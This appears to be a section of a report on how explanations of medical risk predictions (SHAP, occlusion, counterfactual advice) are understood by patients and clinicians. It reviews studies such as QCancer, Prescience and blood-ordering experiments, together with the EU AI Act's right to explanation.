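The way a hospital words a risk can affect decisions. If a drug lowers a patient's risk from 4% to 3%, the doctor can truthfully describe the benefit as a relative reduction ("a quarter lower") or an absolute one ("one fewer case in every 100 people"). *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) cites a review in which people agreed to treatment more readily when they saw the relative reduction. In the same review, people generally understood tables and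 pictographs (rows of icons, some coloured in) better than other formats, but liked bar charts best.

Better wording may not be enough to change what patients believe about their risk. Ngai and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked at their personal risk figures and remembered some of them, but barely changed their beliefs. They relied on what they already thought and tended to underestimate the danger.

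An attribution adds more percentages to the one the patient already struggles to understand. In one explanation from the QCancer study, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". The risk rose by about 31 percentage points, from 1.1% to 31.9%, but readers could think it rose by about a third, to 1.4%.

### Why Joyce Acorn's contributions add up to 108

That sentence is about Joyce Acorn, whose risk is 31.90% according to QCancer. The table shows what her risk would be if one feature at a time matched that of the study's reference patient, a healthy 40-year-old woman.

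| Feature changed | Predicted risk after the change (%) | Occlusion value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty swallowing | 1.1 | 30.8 |
| Age 40 instead of 65 | 3.2 | 28.7 |
| No indigestion | 9.8 | 22.1 |
| Non-smoker instead of heavy smoker | 14.2 | 17.7 |
| No loss of appetite | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Body mass index 25 instead of 30.6 | 34.1 | −2.2 |
| Sum | | 108.4 |

Every row is correct. The values add up to more than three times her risk because occlusion counts a joint effect once for each feature involved, as with the missed payment and card use in the loan table. Joint effects are large here because the risk factors multiply each other's effects. If a healthy person has a risk of 1% and each of two symptoms multiplies it by five, someone with both has a risk of 25%, and removing either symptom lowers it by 20 points.

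The occlusion chart is confusing because people are used to percentages that are shares of a whole. A reader who sees 30.8 beside a total of 31.9 could reasonably think that difficulty swallowing accounts for nearly all of Joyce's risk. The next bar, 28.7 for age, then makes no sense. The instructions above the chart don't include a warning that the numbers won't add up to the total.

Patients can also misread the values as causal. Rago and colleagues suggest that occlusion shows users six changes they could make to get a different result. Joyce can't become 40. Three of the other features are symptoms, which matter because a tumour may be causing them. If a doctor eased her swallowing without treating the tumour, the formula would return about 1%, but she would be in more danger because the main warning sign would be gone. Read causally, the value for weight suggests that she is better off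 staying heavy. Quitting smoking is the only one of the six changes that anyone would recommend, but it would make her a former smoker, not a lifelong non-smoker, and it wouldn't remove an existing cancer.

### What the public and medical students recognised

Rago and colleagues tested explanations like Joyce's on 94 members of the public, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students, who stood in for clinicians. The students' average age was 22. The 94 members of the public do not include five people whom the researchers excluded for failing an attention check.

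Each person read four cases, two with a risk below the 3% referral threshold and two above it. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two of the cases. For the other two, half of each group saw occlusion charts and half saw the occlusion values written as sentences. Every explanation covered six features and began with a short note on how to read it.

Most people could find the most important feature. In the public group, 72% named it correctly in at least three of the four cases, as did 86% of the students. This task was also the attention check.

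Far fewer participants knew what the numbers meant. On a new page, they chose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The paper reports the results as odds, converted below into a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (9–38%) |
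| Medical students | 24% (11–47%) | 39% (28–52%) |

Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than guessing. The difference between SHAP and occlusion was not significant in either group. These are poor results, especially because the note on the previous page had explained the percentage in almost the same words as the correct option.

The test may have underestimated how well people understood SHAP. The correct answer was a vague sentence about "representative importance" based on different configurations of other features. One of the wrong answers was that the percentage is the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. A reader who understood SHAP fairly well might have chosen it, because SHAP values do divide up the difference between two predictions. For occlusion, the correct answer was plain, the change in risk when the feature returns to its reference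 value, but the public still did no better than chance.

People's ratings of their own understanding, from 0 to 10, followed a different pattern.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated the text significantly easier to understand than the SHAP chart, but neither rated the two kinds of chart significantly differently. For the public, the simpler calculation made a difference only when it was written in sentences. The students liked occlusion about equally as a chart and as text.

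Trust was less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart (5.41 against 4.82), while the students trusted the occlusion chart, but not the text, significantly more than the SHAP chart. The researchers conclude that format often matters more than content. This fits the public's ratings well, but the study didn't test SHAP explanations written as sentences, because the researchers doubted that anyone could write a short one that was both faithful and clear. It therefore can't show whether people would have liked SHAP as much as the text if it had also been in words.

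The study does not show that people understood the text better than the charts, because the researchers combined the answers of those who had seen occlusion charts and those who had seen sentences in the test of meaning. A hospital that switched from charts to text because of this study could expect patients to feel more comfortable with the explanation, but would have no evidence that they would understand it better.

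The public group's task also differed from a patient's because the cases addressed readers as the doctor ("Joyce comes to see you") and were not about their own health. Real patients would have a stronger reason to concentrate, though they might also be frightened.

### Studies closer to real patients

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test explanations of medical predictions on lay readers, and even fewer test them on patients reading about their own risk. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) focuses on patients, but much of the other work relies on volunteers who imagine being ill.

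In the newest study, from October 2026, Ngai and colleagues gave 15 people a web page like one a patient portal might offer. It showed a made-up person's risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, with a waterfall chart of the main factors and sliders for age, weight and smoking. Participants treated the data as their own. The researchers recruited classmates, lab-mates and relatives, who were 28 years old on average and mostly had a background in science or technology.

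Even these readers misunderstood basic points. One didn't know what "T2D" meant. Another couldn't tell whether the risk covered the next ten years or a whole lifetime, and others were unsure whether the percentage meant having diabetes now or getting it later. These problems concern the prediction itself rather than SHAP or any other explanation method, and even an exact attribution is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the risk refers to.

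More worryingly, at some slider settings the predicted risk rose when participants lowered the weight. The program had kept cholesterol and all other values fixed, so the model may have been making predictions for a combination of values unlike any in its training data. One participant trusted the model less after seeing this. Another wondered whether the pattern was true and planned to look it up. Distrust was the safer reaction, because the sliders had revealed something about the model, which the second participant was treating as a possible fact about diabetes.

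Several people wanted advice but found none. They could move a slider for weight but not for diet or exercise, and one person's only plan afterward was to find out more. Ngai and colleagues recommend letting people change habits and having the program calculate the effect on weight and cholesterol. That would suit patients much better, but the program would need a causal model of how diet changes the body.

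The researchers also report that participants understood more than they thought they did, whereas Chromik and colleagues found overconfidence with loans. Six of the nine people with complete data scored higher on actual understanding than on their own rating. This evidence is thin, and the two scores may not be directly comparable, because participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 while the researchers scored their understanding from interviews.

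In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) used a chatbot to turn counterfactuals into lifestyle advice for people at high risk of heart disease. They warn that if counterfactuals aren't filtered, an algorithm might recommend intensive running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition, or less exercise to an overweight young person. Their system tries to prevent such advice in four steps.

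1. It searches for counterfactuals that change only features a person can influence.
2. Fixed rules remove suggestions that contradict common sense, such as exercising less.
3. A second use of the language model judges whether the remaining advice is practical for this patient.
4. The chatbot presents the advice with reasons, and the user can object or ask for alternatives.

In a study with 34 non-experts, the chatbot improved the recommendations, and people who had used chatbots before benefited more. A portal that relies on a chatbot may therefore help patients less if they are not used to the technology.

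The filters make the advice safer but the explanation less faithful to the model. If the model predicts a lower risk for people who exercise less, neither the patient nor her doctor finds out. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend prompting the language model to give causal reasoning for each suggestion. The prediction model contains no such reasoning, so the language model supplies it from general medical knowledge, which may well be right. The result is better described as health advice prompted by a prediction than as an explanation of the prediction, and it needs the same checks as other health advice.

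Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can say, after an appointment, what the system recommends, how certain the recommendation is, where the system is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are. Such a test would have revealed the confusion about "T2D" and the ten-year period. It should also cover whether patients know if changing a listed factor would make them healthier.

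### Which rights to an explanation reach patients

In the European Union, a patient may have a weaker right to an explanation than someone refused a loan. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring.

Most medical software becomes high-risk by another route, through Annex I. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports a lawyer's summary that software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from an independent assessor. Article 86 doesn't refer to Annex I, so a program that estimates someone's risk of heart disease can be high-risk without giving the patient any right under Article 86. Van Kolfschooten (2024),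 in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, and Kaltenbrunner, in an article on the Act and shared medical decisions, conclude that the right does not extend to medical devices. Ankolekar describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations, a broader claim than the text of Article 86 supports.

Some health-related systems do appear in Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples.

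| Use of the system | Listed in Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing applications for publicly funded healthcare | Yes |
| Setting prices for health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding who goes first in an emergency department | Yes |
| Checking claims on an existing health insurance policy | No |
| Finding people who may need preventive care, without deciding who is eligible | No |

A product can belong to both annexes. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft applies both sets of rules to emergency triage software that is also a medical device. So being a medical device neither brings software under Article 86 nor exempts it. The draft also includes a system that infers disease stage from how a patient walks in Annex III, because it sorts people by biometric data. If the final guidelines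 keep this example, that patient could ask for an explanation, but a patient whose risk was predicted from a questionnaire might not be able to.

These guidelines are not binding, and the rules for Annex III systems apply only from December 2027. The law that set this date also lets the Commission relax some duties for products such as medical devices where other laws already protect people equally well. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes. The duties that the Commission can relax do not include those in Article 86.

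The GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case helps patients mainly when no human makes the decision. In medicine, a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that the human oversight meant to protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

Some medical systems could still qualify. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a professional only the borderline ones, so a patient with a clear-cut image might get a result that no human has checked. The SCHUFA ruling may also apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score, because the hospital would be in a similar position to the German bank. The argument would be weaker where doctors often overrule the score.

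Beyond these rules, patients depend on national medical law, which requires doctors to give them adequate information about their care. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether this includes telling patients that a doctor used AI. Kaltenbrunner also considers the question open and thinks the AI Act is unlikely to settle it. Disclosure matters more than the wording of any explanation, because a patient who doesn't know that a model contributed to her diagnosis has no reason to ask how the model works.

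## What clinicians do with explained risk predictions

Despite their medical expertise, clinicians are lay users of SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of staff who treat heart disease, one clinician said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Several participants found the axis labels and units unclear until someone briefly explained them. Most then found the chart intuitive and liked the quick overview it gave. Medical training alone doesn't teach people how to interpret SHAP. In the QCancer study, medical students did no better than chance when asked what a SHAP percentage meant.

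Interview participants also asked for normal ranges on the chart. Clinicians judge a test result against what is normal in a healthy person, but SHAP usually compares it with the average patient in the background data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average patient in an intensive care unit has a blood lactate of 4, while a healthy person's is below 2. For a patient with a lactate of 3, the bar could show lactate lowering the predicted risk. A doctor who knows that 3 is abnormal may think the model has made a mistake or, worse, that the patient's lactate is reassuring.

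Researchers often publish SHAP charts without finding out how clinicians read them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that people can misinterpret SHAP without training and that the researchers did not test how clinicians understand or use it. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found that SHAP is the dominant explanation method in their field. They also found that hospitals have largely not adopted the models at the bedside and that there is no standard framework for evaluating them.

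### A warning during surgery

Prescience, which predicts hypoxaemia (a dangerous fall in blood oxygen) during surgery, was one of the first systems to show such explanations beside a live risk alert. Ordinary monitors show the fall only once it has begun. According to the University of Washington, anaesthetists told the developers that they would not be satisfied with a prediction unless they knew the reasons for it.

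*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) describes a system trained on records of more than 50,000 operations at two hospitals. During an operation, the system estimates the risk that the patient's oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. It displays this risk next to the patient's readings, with a bar that shows factors raising the risk in purple and factors lowering it in green. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the typical odds.

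| Factor | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| High body mass index | 1.9 |
| Low volume of gas per breath | 1.4 |
| Normal pulse | 0.75 |
| All other factors | 1.2 |
| Together | 2.4 |

Contributions in log-odds add up, so they multiply once the system converts them into odds multipliers. An anaesthetist can understand "1.9 times the odds" more easily than a log-odds value of 0.64. But how much an odds multiplier changes the probability depends on the typical risk. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises a typical risk of 1% to about 2.4%, and one of 50% to about 71%.

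To test the system, the researchers replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist had the system's help for about half of the cases and judged no case twice. The table gives the AUC of the forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
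| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

These improvements are large, but the experiment can't show that the explanations caused them. The anaesthetists always received the risk and its explanation together, and a group that saw only the risk might have improved just as much. The bottom row also counts against the idea that the explanations helped them catch the system's mistakes. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, when anaesthetists moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. They might have done better in a real operating theatre, where they could have seen the patient.

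Assuming that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, the researchers calculate that they could anticipate 30% with the system, though anticipating an event doesn't always prevent it. About a fifth of the predicted risk depended on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls, but the explanation doesn't show whether changing them would help. For example, the predicted risk rose when patients were receiving a high concentration of oxygen. The researchers suspect confounding, presumably because doctors give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble. An anaesthetist who thought the oxygen was causing the risk might turn it down.

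### The same advice in three formats

A more recent experiment did separate the explanation from the prediction. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, recruited 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. The clinicians read descriptions of chest-surgery patients and decided how much blood to order. They then saw a recommendation from a model that predicts how many units of red blood cells such a patient will need, and could change their decision. Each clinician saw recommendations in three formats, with six cases per format, and the order of the formats varied.

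The first format gave only the model's result. The second added a SHAP chart highlighting the three features that contributed most. The third added a written clinical interpretation of the result.

The researchers measured how far the advice shifted decisions with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order four units, the model recommends two, and she changes her order to three. She moved halfway to the model's recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it completely would give 1.

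| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.32 | 68.53 | 72.74 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |

All four scores rose with each addition. On the usability questionnaire, clinicians said they felt more confident using the system and would like to use it more often. Adding a SHAP chart did not change how complex they found it. The low satisfaction score for the result alone means little, because that format contained no explanation to rate.

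Responses varied by seniority and department. Senior doctors moved 34% of the way towards the bare result, compared with 51% for trainees, but both groups moved 73% of the way when they also had SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Among doctors in surgical departments, the weight of advice changed little across the three formats (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58), and the difference could be due to chance, but their trust rose about as much as other doctors' did. These subgroups are small, but the surgical results suggest that people can report more trust in a system without following it more.

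The third format always included the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether a few sentences of clinical interpretation would have worked as well without it.

More importantly, clinicians can follow advice more without making better decisions. Suppose the surgeon's patient will need four units, as she first planned. Each step towards the model's recommendation of two leaves the patient shorter of blood, yet raises the surgeon's weight of advice, from 0 if she keeps her plan to 1 if she adopts the model's. The formula gives the same score for following good and bad advice. A helpful explanation would raise the weight when the recommendation was right and lower it when it was wrong, but an average over all cases can't show whether that happened. A hospital that chose the third format because of these results could expect its doctors to follow the model more, which would be good for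 patients only if the model were usually better than the doctors.

### When researchers checked the decisions

Such checks are hard in intensive care because doctors often disagree about the right dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple display of feature importance. The AI recommendation strongly influenced prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations had influenced them.

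This result differs from that of the blood-ordering experiment, where SHAP increased the weight of advice from 0.50 to 0.61. The two studies used different tasks, models and displays, so neither result refutes the other. But the mismatch between ratings and behaviour is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires when choosing a clinical explanation.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), from the same group, tracked where 19 intensive care doctors looked while treating six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise the prescription. They looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, apparently sensing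 that something was wrong, but did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations that came with them.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a related simulation in which doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Before seeing it, doctors with the same information had prescribed very different doses. Those whose doses were furthest from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

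In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The AI predictions they saw came from a standard model or from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

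| Model | Change with prediction alone (points) | Change with prediction and explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the 11-point loss by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had helped clinicians recognise a biased model, they should have prevented most of the loss. The explanations were highlighted images rather than SHAP charts, but with either format clinicians have to notice that the model relied on something irrelevant.

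Explanations written by a language model have not clearly improved doctors' accuracy either. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Each doctor received an AI model's predictions in one of four formats: alone, with a heat map, with similar images, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V. Before seeing any AI advice, doctors named the right condition first in 11.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation.

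The difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so it doesn't show that written explanations make doctors less accurate. The researchers also varied whether the AI's advice came before or after the doctor's own diagnosis, which split the doctors into eight groups of only about 19 each. The study gives no evidence that the explanations improved accuracy, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

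Xu and colleagues did find that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations than with no AI (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08). This could help in practice, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

The researchers also describe the doctors as resilient, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because doctors who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A doctor could replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis and be no less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides better evidence. A larger share of the students than of the doctors got cases right only when the AI was right, which suggests that experience offers some protection.

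Members of the public did not have this protection. In a simpler task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole, the written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong.

Even doctors became more vulnerable to the AI's errors when they saw the written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share who were right only when the AI was right was then 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The order did not affect final accuracy in the experiment, but asking the doctor first takes little effort and records her independent judgment.

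A smaller study used structured patient data, which is closer to the usual setting for SHAP. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with an expert panel's and found a slight but non-significant improvement. These are the right three conditions to compare, but eight clinicians are too few to detect a modest benefit.

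### When two explanations conflict

Clinicians may also see different reasons for the same alert, since explanation methods often disagree. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses, all Australian intensive care experts, about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's usual alarm. The interviewers showed them two patients, each with two lists of the three main factors behind the warning, one from each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, and the other didn't list it. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

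The experts were not especially bothered by the conflict between the lists. They saw the warning as a reason to examine the patient, which they would do whichever list was right. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior doctor compared the lists to different pieces of evidence that lead to the same conclusion. When the experts did notice a discrepancy, they examined the system's output more closely rather than dismissing it.

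This attitude is reasonable when an alert only prompts clinicians to check on the patient. It would be riskier if the explanation guided treatment. If one list pointed to breathing and the other to blood pressure, a doctor who acted on the wrong one could lose time.

The experts could also tolerate the conflict easily because every prediction they saw in the interviews was correct. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is right, and a poor explanation might be the only sign that it is wrong. The researchers call for further work on cases where the prediction itself conflicts with the clinician's reasoning.

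Experts expected to need explanations most while getting used to a tool, and less once it had proved accurate. They also thought junior staff would benefit more than senior staff. But people who are still learning are less able to recognise a wrong explanation, so the staff who want explanations most may also be the easiest to mislead.

### Showing how the risk has changed

Ten of the 14 experts wanted explanations to focus on information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. A patient breathing 24 times a minute may be recovering if the rate was 32 an hour ago, or getting worse if it was 14. A SHAP chart for a single moment gives one value for the breathing rate, so it doesn't show whether the patient is recovering or getting worse.

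Prescience's display draws the explanation for each minute as a narrow column and places the columns side by side, so the anaesthetist can see when each factor began to affect the predicted risk. In one recorded operation, the predicted risk jumped, and the display showed that a drop in the amount of gas the patient was exhaling per breath had driven the jump. The patient then developed hypoxaemia.

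In another study, 206 clinicians assessed a force plot over time, a bar chart over time and a heat map as ways to explain a model's predictions of which intensive care patients would soon need a ventilator. They found the heat map the most useful and the closest to how they work. This result is about perceived usefulness and doesn't show that the heat map would improve doctors' decisions about ventilation.

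Designers also have to distinguish a chart of the patient's readings over time from a chart of those readings' SHAP values over time. A reading's SHAP value can change while the reading stays constant, because another feature that interacts with it has changed. If the model uses only the latest reading, the trend shown beside the alert is useful to the doctor but did not affect the prediction.

### Scrutiny or validation

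Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians or other users evaluated explanations. Most used methods such as SHAP or heat maps, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in the diagnosis, but they often required more mental effort and did not match how doctors reason. In one study of 112 clinicians and developers, the developers wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its output made clinical sense. In another study, explanations made cardiologists more confident without changing their decisions.

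The review classifies every study as finding positive or neutral perceptions. Given the results on accuracy, this probably reflects what researchers chose to measure. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, for example, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation for a prediction of death in hospital. Fifteen preferred reasons written by a language model, and twelve preferred words highlighted by LIME. The researchers had checked the examples for obvious errors beforehand, so the ranking can't show which format would best help clinicians notice such errors.

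There is still a good case that explanations help clinicians scrutinise predictions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, argues that they let a team discuss a patient's prediction in a meeting and detect implausible behaviour in the model. Clinicians can recognise some faulty explanations. In Hou and Wang's survey, 21 participants complained that one method highlighted irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". Gambetti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which radiologists learned false lessons from a poor AI system, and explanations reduced the harm. In another study they cover, some of the 24 intensive care clinicians adopted only the parts of a recommended sepsis treatment that they agreed with.

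Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that explanations can't provide the reassurance doctors want about an individual patient. An explanation shows roughly which facts the model used, and the doctor must then decide whether it used them sensibly. She will tend to assume it did if she would have chosen the same facts. A heart specialist interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reacted this way, noting that the chart put the expected blood test first. This shows the model is using a sensible test, but the prediction could still be wrong.

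They would rather have hospitals validate models thoroughly by checking predictions against outcomes for many patients, including some at other hospitals. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, even though scientists still disagree about how it works.

The pneumonia models are a reason to qualify this argument. Their low risk predictions for patients with asthma would have looked accurate when checked against similar hospital records. Researchers found the danger by reading a rule that one of the models had learned. A trial could also have exposed it, but only by letting a model send patients with asthma home.

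But the people who found the asthma rule were inspecting a whole model before anyone used it, and they had time to ask why the pattern existed. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for that kind of audit. They object to relying on explanations at the bedside, and the experiments with biased and unsafe advice mostly support that objection. A hospital with limited money should therefore put validation first, and have clinicians inspect the model's general behaviour before it goes live.

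Validation doesn't show whether the model lacks an important fact about a particular patient. Anaesthetists surveyed for the Prescience study ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the things they considered before an operation. The hospitals' data recorded neither well, and neither was important in the model. An anaesthetist who knows that her patient has severe asthma should therefore treat the predicted risk as too low, but a chart of the largest contributions gives her no warning. The FCA's credit experiment suggested that people find it hard to notice a missing row. The display could state, "This prediction may not account for asthma or lung disease," which requires no SHAP values.
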